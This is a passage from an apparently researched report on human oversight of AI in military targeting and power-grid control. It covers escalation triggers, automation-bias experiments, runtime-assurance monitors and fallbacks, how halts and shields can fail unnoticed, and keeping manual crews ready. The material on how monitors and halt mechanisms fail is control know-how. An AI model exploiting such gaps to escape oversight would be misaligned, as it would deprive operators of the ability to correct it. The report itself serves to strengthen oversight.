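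The cut-off for expected civilian casualties appears in each operation's rules of engagement and has varied widely. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from Washington. In the later campaign against Islamic State, an official report found that a strike at Hatra in Iraq had violated a standard of zero expected civilian casualties, written as "NCV = 0", according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that by April 2016 the US military had become more tolerant of civilian casualties as it put more pressure on the group. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an Israeli order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths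 in each strike in Gaza.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and officials later discussed whether to restore it or adopt a non-numerical standard, according to Defense Daily. A classified instruction has replaced the 2015 one, so outsiders cannot check how analysts make the estimate today.

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs warned against treating the collateral damage estimate as a precise count. It leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence analysts cannot predict, and it assumes that weapons work as designed. They also wrote that commanders should not delay an attack on a lawful target solely because of the estimate.

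### When the estimate itself rests on AI

The cut-off has the same weakness as the second approval that The Cove proposes, because an AI tool's mistake can lower the estimate that should prompt the review. Suppose the tool has mislabelled the block of flats, which is really a school with 30 people per thousand square feet during the day. The correct estimate would be 23 casualties, but the analyst will calculate one, which is within the cut-off.

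A mistake about the target is worse, because the method counts civilians in nearby buildings and in targets with both military and civilian uses, but not people inside a purely military target. If a database lists a school as a naval building, as happened at Minab, the estimate leaves out the pupils. Under the Joint Chiefs' instruction, the casualty analyst is not primarily responsible for confirming a target's identity, so the analyst may not look for this mistake.

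The targeting tool and the casualty estimate may also use the same data. Defense Daily reported that US analysts used algorithms, along with studies of civilians' daily routines, to inform targeting against Islamic State. A colonel who receives a recommendation and a casualty estimate may think they support each other when both rely on the same outdated record.

Commanders could fix part of this problem by having an analyst make the estimate twice, first assuming that the tool had identified the target correctly, then assuming the most harmful plausible alternative, such as a school. If the second estimate exceeded the cut-off and nobody had ruled out the alternative with evidence from outside the tool, the strike would go to someone who could check. In a city, this would send many strikes for review, since almost any large building could be a school or a clinic. But an analyst could clear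 most of them with one recent image each, leaving the cases that most needed attention.

### The time budget

Escalation takes time at five stages. Someone must detect the problem, notify the recipient and give them enough information to understand it. The recipient must then decide, and staff or equipment must carry out the decision. The table divides the 90 seconds in The Cove's scene of a coalition strike and the 30 minutes that NERC allows for the most serious grid violations. The two totals and the legal officer's 30 seconds, shown under "Decision", come from those sources, and the other figures are illustrative.

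| Stage | Strike | Grid violation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Notification | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Understanding | 35 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Decision | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Action | 10 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Total | 90 seconds | 30 minutes |

In The Cove's scene, the commander has 35 seconds to understand a case that an ally's intelligence staff built over 16 hours. That is enough time for perhaps one question, which the commander has to think up on the spot. A unit could at least choose that question beforehand.

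The grid supervisor has much more time, but less than the full 30 minutes. If power stations need 12 minutes to change their output, the supervisor must give the order by the 18th minute. A trigger that specified only the 30-minute limit could leave the supervisor waiting for a call back until it was too late to act, so the trigger should also set the latest time for a decision.

A headquarters that sets its own 90-second limit for approving a strike on a building can usually take longer, so the most useful person to escalate to is someone with the authority to postpone the strike.

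Power grid emergencies sometimes develop too quickly for software to wait for human approval. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of a substation under cyberattack. Software may need to isolate the substation within milliseconds to prevent a cascading failure, but human approval takes minutes. They conclude that people must exercise their authority in advance, by setting limits on what the software may do. In their scenario, the software can block suspicious network traffic by itself, but needs human authorization to operate switches or change the settings of protective relays. This reserves escalation for actions that could directly cut off customers, though a fast attacker could still do damage before anyone answered the authorization request.

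### Experiments on AI advice

The recipient may judge poorly even with enough time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could turn an escalation into a formality.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 135 and 423 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

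When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers were right 72% and 65% of the time, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 54% and 41% of the time. In the second experiment, participants changed their answers 65% of the time even when the robot was a plain machine with no human face or voice that showed its disagreement in a text box.

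The participants were not necessarily foolish to change their answers. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had no good way to find out that the robot was guessing. If it had been as accurate as they were, both answers would have been equally likely to be correct when they disagreed, and changing about half the time would have been reasonable. The experiments therefore show most clearly what happens when someone has to review advice they cannot check. A colonel with only the tool's screen to go on would be in much the same position. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with trained personnel.

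In a larger experiment, participants could check the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from visible features, with seven or ten seconds for each. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People with moderate knowledge and experience may therefore be the most inclined to follow AI advice, but the differences are modest and changing an answer was often correct.

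Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had reportedly been tested extensively, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

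This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

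The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which probably exaggerates the problem. According to the paper, this figure covers rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the total of 516 rounds for the cadets almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with them, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

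People's reported trust may also differ from how they act. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned a robot's moral judgement, and none reported following it blindly. Probably few of Holbrook's participants would have said they followed a robot blindly either.

There is much less evidence about grid operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads after equipment fails. It measured how long the operator took, how far the grid remained outside its limits and how the operator's heart rate varied, as a sign of mental effort. These measures would suit a larger study, but this one had only one pilot participant.

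None of these experiments gives an error rate for a trained crew. Crews know their equipment and may have seen it fail, so they should be harder to mislead than students. But they also work under fear, fatigue and orders, and their training may teach them to trust the machine.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy trained their crews differently on similar air-defence systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify a threat and wait for a person to fire, or fire automatically unless a person stops them.

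Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the Patriot's default, and critics found that training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, an operator had the authority to refuse the shot but too little independent information to know that they should.

The Navy preferred that people make decisions, and several trained sailors took part in identifying each aircraft even when Aegis could do it automatically. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

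People died in one case because the crew accepted the machine's identification, and in the other because the crew rejected it. Telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore not have prevented both accidents. The crews needed a quick way to check the fact in dispute, such as whether the aircraft was climbing. CSET's comparison rests on a few accidents in very different conditions, so it cannot show which service's approach is safer overall.

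### Too many alarms and referrals

A recipient who could handle one problem well may fail when many arrive together. According to CSET, when an Air France airliner's autopilot switched off over the Atlantic in 2009, the crew faced so many warnings that they struggled to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Control room operators face the same problem. The British safety regulator found that before a 1994 explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

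Referrals can overwhelm a reviewer well before they fill the working day. Suppose an officer takes ten minutes on average to review an AI recommendation. If three referrals an hour arrive at random, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of about ten minutes before the officer can start on each one. With five an hour, the average wait rises to 50 minutes, even though the officer could in theory handle six. The officer will be tempted to shorten the reviews, so the tool's mistakes will be more likely to get through when it is producing the most recommendations.

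A workload limit should therefore slow the targeting tool down instead of speeding up the reviewer. For example, if more than three recommendations were waiting, the tool would have to stop issuing new ones for non-urgent targets. A grid control room can't stop a storm from causing alarms, but it can group alarms that share a cause and show the most serious group first.

### Is the human check a safeguard?

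Supporters of human approval have good reasons to consider it essential. Deciding whether an attack is proportionate requires a commander's judgement, and a person may notice something missing from the tool's data, such as a sports field painted beside a supposed naval building. A person can also refuse an order and answer for the decision afterwards.

Critics reply that human approval can become a formality that mainly shifts blame. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person who only approves a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure", because attention fades and skills decay. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that the United States and Israel give people a formal veto over AI-generated targets, but that speed, incentives and automation bias make real control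 improbable. The paper overstates some of its evidence, for example by treating it as nearly certain that AI chose the school in Minab. Its general argument is still plausible, and it supports keeping human reviewers and giving them better conditions.

The disagreement is largely about how many mistakes a reviewer catches. Suppose a tool makes 340 recommendations a day and 34 are wrong. A 20-second check that catches 5% of the mistakes would leave about 32, while a ten-minute check against a new image that catches 60% would leave about 14. The longer checks would take about 57 hours of work a day, which would require eight analysts on eight-hour shifts. These catch rates are invented, but a headquarters could measure its own. If its reviewers caught almost nothing, their approval would do little except establish who is to blame.

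Requiring independent evidence would probably improve the catch rate most. The Cove proposes that the legal officer ask whether the unit can show that a target is lawful using evidence independent of the AI. A unit could make this a condition of approval and reject any recommendation without such evidence, regardless of the tool's confidence. Reviewers could also record their own identification before they see the tool's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a similar delay, or showing the AI's advice only on request, and note that comparable measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The effect may not be as large in combat.

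### When nobody answers

An escalation trigger also needs a default for when the recipient does not respond in time. Patriot and Aegis each have two firing modes. If the operator does not respond, one mode holds fire and the other fires, yet officials could truthfully say that a person supervises both.

For a planned strike, the default should be not to attack. If the reviewing colonel is asleep or the radio fails, the recommendation lapses and the staff can submit it again. The unit may lose a target this way, but the staff won't be tempted to treat silence as consent. Staff who want the strike also have a reason to make sure the reviewer is available.

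Doing nothing can be more dangerous than acting when a missile is approaching. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by CSET warned that electronic identification equipment might be faulty, but told sailors who were short of time to assume an aircraft was hostile if they could not get the correct response. This default protects the ship but endangers an airliner with a broken transponder. Commanders could limit it to objects that move like missiles, and require a person's approval before firing on anything that could be a passenger aircraft.

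On the grid, an overloaded line keeps heating while the supervisor waits for an answer. The default should therefore be a protective action that engineers have tested, such as lowering the output of certain power stations at the 18th minute. An unanswered recommendation from an AI tool should still lapse, because nobody has checked it.

Armed forces and grid operators could compare these designs by planting mistaken recommendations in exercises with their own crews, while varying the workload and whether reviewers had independent evidence. About 90 planted mistakes in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 70%, if the results were independent. They would also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers rejected, since a crew could catch every mistake by rejecting every recommendation.

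## Halting a system and what takes over

When an AI system stops, its work passes to a simpler program, a procedure or a person, so the halt is only as safe as this fallback. A control room that switches off an AI demand forecast and returns to an older statistical one loses a little accuracy. But switching off an AI controller when nothing else is ready to regulate the voltage may cause a blackout.

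### Runtime assurance

Engineers can use a controller that they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, if they surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. They call this runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common version, the Simplex architecture, which adds a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. Applied to a grid, it works like this:

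1. The unverified controller proposes an action, such as raising a power station's output by 50 megawatts.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the grid after that action.
3. If the predicted state is safe, the switch passes the action to the equipment unchanged.
4. If it is unsafe, the switch sends the backup controller's action instead.

The backup controller runs continuously, so it always has an action ready. Engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, but they don't have to prove anything about the neural network. Some systems store the latest course of action they have calculated to be safe and can return to it at any time, so they don't rely on a verified backup. A grid operator could similarly store a dispatch plan that had passed a full simulation, though the plan would be out of date as soon as a storm disabled another line.

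Runtime assurance needs a definition of safety that a computer can check before the system acts. A computer can check line flows and voltages this way, but not the identity of a target, because simulating a missile's flight cannot show whether the building it would hit is a school. Runtime assurance could keep a drone inside its permitted area but could not correct a wrong identification.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

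The switch must act while the grid is in a recoverable state, meaning the fallback can still keep it within safe limits. The grid leaves that state before it reaches the safety limit, often well before.

Suppose a line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts, and a faulty AI controller is making the flow rise by 20 megawatts a minute. Detecting the problem takes three minutes, handing control to a dispatcher takes four, and power stations need another eight to change their output enough to stop the rise. The flow will rise by 300 megawatts in those 15 minutes, so the halt has to be triggered by the time it reaches 700. If the control room waited until 900, which still looks safe, the flow would reach 1,200 before the fallback stopped the rise.

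The threshold is the safety limit minus the rate of change multiplied by the time the fallback needs. For the rate, engineers should use the fastest rise they consider plausible. At 30 megawatts a minute, the threshold would fall to 550 megawatts.

A fixed threshold of 700 megawatts would cause many false alarms, because a line can safely carry a steady 800 all afternoon. A better trigger would take effect when the line is less than 15 minutes from its 1,000-megawatt limit at the current rate of increase. A flow of 800 megawatts that is rising by five a minute would reach the limit in 40 minutes. This calculation gives no warning of a sudden jump, such as when a neighbouring line fails and its load shifts at once, so the limit must already leave room for that.

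A faster fallback lets the operator keep using the AI for longer. If automatic equipment could detect the problem and take over in five minutes, the threshold would rise from 700 to 900 megawatts. If the trigger takes effect too often, the operator may therefore do better to speed up the fallback than to loosen the trigger.

The switching rule can fail if the monitor checks only that the next state is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 megawatts, the flow is 880, and the monitor predicts the flow five minutes ahead. It predicts 980 and allows the action. Five minutes later it predicts 1,080 and switches to the backup, which needs 15 minutes, but the flow will reach the limit in one minute. Designers therefore have to define a safe state as one from which the backup can recover.

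The same reasoning applies to longer tasks. Most runtime assurance for vehicles guards against immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. An armed drone needs a similar check on its fuel. If it is 20 minutes from the nearest safe landing place and has fuel for only ten, a halt will bring it down where it could hit people.

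### Experiments on simulated grids

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that hands over control when its AI is too uncertain. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets generators, batteries and other equipment on a local distribution network. Several copies of one part of the neural network predict how well each action will turn out. When their predictions differ widely, the conditions are probably unfamiliar, and a conventional optimisation program takes control. It calculates the cheapest settings that keep the distribution network within its modelled limits.

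Zhang set the threshold by collecting simulated situations in which the AI had done much worse than a reference controller, then choosing a level of disagreement that would catch 90% of them. The main test used a low-voltage network with 907 connection points. The fallback took over in 75.8% of the day-long test episodes and removed 94.0% of the AI's excess penalty for breaking network limits in critical situations. With a threshold set to catch 80% of the bad situations, the fallback took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess.

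A fallback that takes over on three days out of four is in effect the main controller. Zhang created abnormal conditions, such as demand surges and false sensor readings, so the fallback would probably take over less often in ordinary use. Even so, the operator would need enough computing power to run the optimisation program on most days, which weakens the case for using a faster AI.

Zhang also compared this measure of uncertainty with simpler detectors of unfamiliar conditions. These recognised abnormal days almost as well, but their scores were only weakly related to how badly the AI then performed. Zhang's measure correlated with lost performance (0.61) and with the extra cost of broken limits (0.46). This is a good reason to base a halt on expected harm instead of novelty, since many unfamiliar days are harmless.

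*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an AI that adjusts 48 generators on a 140-bus model of the grid in north-eastern North America (a bus is a point where lines and equipment connect). The system checks each action before it takes effect. One check estimates the power flow on all 233 lines. Another simulates the grid's frequency for the next second and rejects any action that would make it fall below 59.4 hertz or change too fast. After a rejection, control returns to conventional automatic generation control, the software that grid operators already use to adjust power stations.

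In the main test, wind turbines had replaced 14 of the simulated grid's large generators, which reduced the energy stored in spinning machines, and the checks rejected about 1% of the AI's actions. When Shamseldein restored the original amount of stored energy, or cut it by only half as much, the checks rejected 99.9%. The grid stayed within its limits throughout, so a dispatcher who looked only at the frequency would not have known that the AI was in effect switched off. The rejection rate should therefore have its own trigger. For example, if the checks rejected more than 5% of actions in an hour, the rules could require the shift supervisor to halt the AI completely and call an engineer.

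Shamseldein attributes the rejections to training on a grid with less stored energy. This can't be the full explanation, because stored energy in the training data varied over a range that included both levels at which the AI failed.

The experiment also provides little evidence that the fallback could rescue a grid in trouble. The simulator forces supply to equal demand at every step, so the frequency stays near 60 hertz whichever controller is in charge. Of 20 simulated line failures, 19 produced no usable result because the power-flow program could not find a solution. The checks also cannot detect oscillations between regions. Shamseldein acknowledges all these limits.

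Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tests a "safety shield" that simulates one step ahead. If an action would load any line above 98% of its limit, the shield replaces it with no action at all. Malik forced a line to fail on a small simulated grid and measured how many steps, up to 200, the grid survived:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average rejections |
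|---|---|---|---|
| AI without the shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| AI with the shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level AI with the shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped the simple AI, but lines still reached 114% of their limits on average. Doing nothing is a poor fallback once a line is overloaded, because the overload remains. The two-level AI did best mainly because it chose better actions and hardly needed the shield. On a larger grid, the AI without a shield also survived all 200 steps, so that test could not show that the shield prevented failures. Malik's paper describes the fallback inconsistently and still contains drafting notes, so its figures should be read with extra caution.

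A shield has an unrealistic advantage in tests where the simulator it uses for predictions also determines what happens. A real grid always differs somewhat from the operator's model of it, as MISO learned in 2003. Real measurements can also arrive late or be false. Zhang fed false measurements to the AI, but a fallback that reads the same measurements can go wrong too. None of these experiments includes a dispatcher who has to understand the situation and take over.

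Grid operators could close part of this gap by running the monitor and fallback alongside a real control room for a year without connecting them to any equipment. They would learn how often the switch would have acted and whether the fallback's instructions made sense, but not what happens after the fallback takes control.

A fallback also affects who loses power in a shortage. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) simulates a day on which a utility has to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours of demand. The normal controller cuts 49.7 megawatt-hours from a protected group of customers with medical or accessibility needs and 26.8 from other customers. The fallback, which shares the cuts in proportion to demand and exempts some lines, cuts 14.2 from the protected group and 62.3 from the others. The data are synthetic and Mushkani held the total constant, so the result mainly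 illustrates that engineers should decide how to share cuts before an emergency.

### When many devices disconnect at once

The simplest fallback for a machine is to disconnect from the grid. This usually protects the machine, but it can endanger everyone else on the grid if many machines disconnect at once. Three recent events, none of them an AI failure, show how this can happen.

On 10 July 2024 a lightning protection device failed on a transmission line in Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, which caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centres in the area were set to switch to their own backup power if the voltage dropped three times within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them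 by hand.

About 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at the third drop, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. With less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it. The grid was not in serious danger, but its operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

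The data centres' rule has nearly all the parts of a good trigger, including a threshold, a time window and a required action. Each owner also had good reason to adopt it, because switching to batteries costs far less than losing computers. POWER Magazine wrote in August 2026 that "no individual setting was wrong". The trouble arose because companies copied the same designs from site to site.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a damaged line in the same utility's territory led data centres to disconnect about 3,800 megawatts of load. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports, as preliminary findings, that roughly 3,000 megawatts disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused about 1,000 more to disconnect about a minute later. The grid's protective equipment had isolated the damaged line correctly. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the operating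 committee at PJM, said of the data centres, "They should not disconnect from the grid."

Regulators are starting to respond. In July 2026, Texas approved rules that require data centres to stay connected during, or "ride through", such disturbances (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). NERC has drafted national standards for computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In August, however, Wharton said that NERC's first set of standards would not include a minimum ride-through requirement, which would probably follow in 2027.

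On 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain and Portugal disconnected instead of customers, and the result was far worse. The grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, sets out the sequence. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

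The generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Many had been helping to hold it down, so each disconnection raised the voltage for those that remained. The highest voltage that Spain allowed in normal operation was already close to the level at which generators disconnect. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. The panel found no single cause, and also blamed weak voltage control by both renewable and conventional power stations.

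Two fallbacks failed as well. Spain has devices called shunt reactors that lower the voltage, but staff switch them on by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time. Automatic equipment then cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting demand tends to raise the voltage further.

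AI controllers could create the same danger if their monitors used similar thresholds. Suppose 40 large batteries, each supplying 50 megawatts, have the same AI controller and disconnect whenever its monitor detects unfamiliar conditions. A single storm could remove 2,000 megawatts at once. Giving each battery a slightly different threshold would help if the disconnections did not affect what the monitors measure. Different thresholds would have helped much less in Spain, where each disconnection pushed the voltage towards the next generator's threshold.

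It would be safer to halt the AI without disconnecting the battery. A simple controller with fixed settings could keep the battery's output steady and help regulate the voltage. Grid planners should also treat all devices that share a trigger as one element when they apply the N-1 rule, and check that the grid would survive if all 40 batteries stopped together.

### Stopping part of a system

Operators can often reduce what a controller does without halting it. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya, 2026) proposes such a method for inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. When an inverter is damaged or under attack, a human operator allows the voltage to stray further from its target so that the inverter keeps some capacity in reserve.

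Suppose an inverter can supply at most 10 units of power, engineers set a soft limit of 8, and the controller's command is 11. Without the method, the inverter would run at its maximum of 10 and have no reserve for the next disturbance. When the command exceeds the soft limit, the proposed formula sets the output to (*u* + 8*μ*)/(1 + *μ*), where *u* is the command and *μ* is a number the operator chooses. With *μ* = 1, the inverter supplies 9.5 units. With *μ* = 3, it supplies 8.75, which leaves a larger reserve but regulates the voltage less accurately. Dehghani and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and it relies on the operator judging the damage well enough to choose a sensible *μ*.

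A targeting headquarters can also stop part of its work:

| What stops | Example of a cause | What continues | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement | An analyst sees children near the target | All other strikes | A new review, or no strike |
| One function | The ranking tool favours sites with old records | Maps, video and messages | Staff rank the targets |
| One class of target | The detector mistakes buses for missile launchers | Detection of ships and aircraft | Analysts search the footage for launchers |
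| The whole system | An intruder has altered the shared database | Equipment that does not use the database | Separate maps, radios and records |

Stopping a single engagement disrupts other operations the least, but how late it can be done depends on the weapon. Some weapons can be aborted in flight. An artillery shell can't be stopped once it is fired, so the crew has to hear of any doubt before then.

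A headquarters can stop one function only if engineers built the functions to work separately. Otherwise, commanders will be reluctant to stop a faulty ranking tool, because they would also lose their map of friendly troops. Staff also need to know which functions depend on one another. If the detector is faulty, a ranking tool that uses its detections will produce bad rankings even if the tool itself works correctly.

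Halting the tool for only one class of target keeps most of it in use, but identifying the faulty class takes more evidence. With Wald's test, staff need about 115 verified outcomes on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. If the outcomes are spread evenly across ten classes and staff test each class separately, reaching 115 in a single class will take ten times as long. Until staff have that evidence, a cautious commander might halt all the classes that share a sensor or a set of training images.

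### Attack and defence

Pausing the planning of attacks on fixed sites often does little harm compared with a mistaken strike, so even a slight suspicion of a fault justifies a halt under the rule *H*/(*H* + *F*). But soldiers under fire may need a strike within minutes, and a halt could get them killed. The commander could exempt their requests from the halt if a soldier who can see the target identifies it without the tool.

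In missile defence, a full halt can be deadly. Suppose 12 missiles arrive within two minutes. An automatic system can engage all of them, while a crew working by hand needs 30 seconds for each and can engage only four. If 80% of engagements succeed, an average of 2.4 missiles will get through with the automatic system on and 8.8 with it off. The crew would need to see a very serious risk of the system firing on friendly aircraft to justify turning it off.

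A simpler automatic mode would be a better fallback. It could fire automatically only at objects that fall steeply at several times the speed of an airliner, and require a person's approval to fire at anything else. This mode would serve as the backup controller in runtime assurance, and engineers could test its few rules thoroughly.

Simple rules can also be wrong, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed. Engineers would therefore have to test the simpler mode in heavy friendly air traffic, and the mode should require confirmation from a second radar when time allows. Where two batteries protect the same area, commanders could also halt one and keep the other running, provided that the batteries do not share the suspected fault.

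### Keeping people ready to take over

Plans for AI often name manual operation as the fallback, but it can become unworkable because people lose skills they don't use and managers are tempted to cut staff who seem to have little to do. The necessary equipment may also be removed. A headquarters that has dismantled the data systems Maven replaced cannot return to them in an emergency.

Automation also leaves people with the hardest cases. A dispatcher who relies on an AI controller on ordinary days gets no practice running the grid by hand, then has to take over in a storm that the AI could not handle. A new dispatcher may never have done the job without the AI.

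After a targeting tool is halted, the number of analysts limits how many targets can be researched properly. Suppose an AI tool helps a headquarters prepare 340 targets a day, and a halt leaves the work to 20 analysts. If each target takes four hours to research properly, they can prepare 40 in an eight-hour day. If commanders still demand 340, each analyst will have about 28 minutes per target and will make many more mistakes. A rule that halts a targeting tool should therefore also reduce the number of strikes, because otherwise the halt may only replace the tool's errors with those of exhausted people.

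People can also keep up manual operation for only a limited time. Mushkani proposes limiting halts to four hours if ordered by the engineers on duty, 72 hours if ordered by the city and 30 days if ordered by a civic board. The exact limits matter less than whether the fallback can last as long as the halt. If a control room has enough trained dispatchers for only two shifts, its managers need to find more people before the second shift ends.

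Drills are the best way to find out whether a fallback works. Mushkani would require drills and simulations of each fallback before a system enters use, and regular drills afterwards. The operator should sometimes actually switch the tool off, at a quiet time and without warning the crew, because people who expect a drill will prepare for it. The operator also needs simulator exercises with several failures at once, because a shutdown at a quiet time does not test how a crew copes with a storm.

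Drills would also provide measurements to replace the 15-minute guess in the overloaded line example. Suppose ten drills take 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 19 minutes. A threshold based on the average of 12.1 minutes would be 758 megawatts, but the crews in three of the ten drills would have been too slow. To allow for the slowest crew, the threshold would have to be 620 megawatts. The operator could try to learn what delayed that crew and raise the threshold after fixing it.

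An unready fallback should itself trigger limits on the AI. For example, the shift supervisor would have to restrict the AI to giving advice if no crew had completed a successful drill in the past 90 days, or if fewer than two people on a shift could run the grid by hand. Managers would dislike having the AI restricted because of a missed drill or a vacant post, so the rule would give them a strong reason to hold the drills and keep the staff. It would also take effect on an ordinary day, when the crew still had time to take over safely.

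## Changing a system and returning it to service

After a halt, engineers usually have to change the system before anyone can use it again. Unless its owner retires it, the options are to restrict its use, alter a threshold, correct its data, or retrain or replace the model. Each of these changes can invalidate some of the test results and other evidence behind the original approval, and fixing one error can cause another.

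### Four kinds of change

Restricting a system's use may make its old reference level invalid, even though the model stays the same. The detector that averaged 62% in a mostly clear month should average 70% if the unit stops using it on cloudy images. If the unit kept 62% as its reference level, it would not notice a drop of eight percentage points in clear weather. The restriction also sends every cloudy image to analysts, who then have less time to check the rest.

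Staff can often change a threshold in a settings menu within a minute. But if they raise a detector's threshold so that it mistakes fewer trucks for launchers, it will also miss more launchers, which may fire on friendly troops.

New scores can also disrupt other software that uses them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the second perform worse, even if the second is unchanged. A tool that ranks targets by a detector's scores would have the same weakness.

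Correcting data can cause new errors, partly because a model may depend on the old ones. Suppose engineers trained a demand forecast on readings from a temperature sensor that had read two degrees too high for years. Repairing the sensor will make the forecast worse until they retrain it. In targeting, a headquarters might delete all its oldest records to avoid another strike like the one in Minab, and so lose the entries that mark old hospitals as protected.

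Retraining a model can change its answer to any input. Suppose the old model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 80. The new model may have corrected 50 of the old errors and made 30 new ones. Its error rate is lower, but analysts who had learned when to doubt the old model won't expect the 30 new mistakes. Engineers should therefore compare the two models' answers image by image, as well as their error rates.

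### When the Pentagon requires a new review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when a modified autonomous weapon differs "substantially" from the version officials approved. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and it must put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. Three senior officials must approve the modified weapon before formal development, and three (two of them the same) must approve it again before fielding. Kahn (2023) points out in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the review also applies when a modification adds autonomous functions to a weapon already in service for years.

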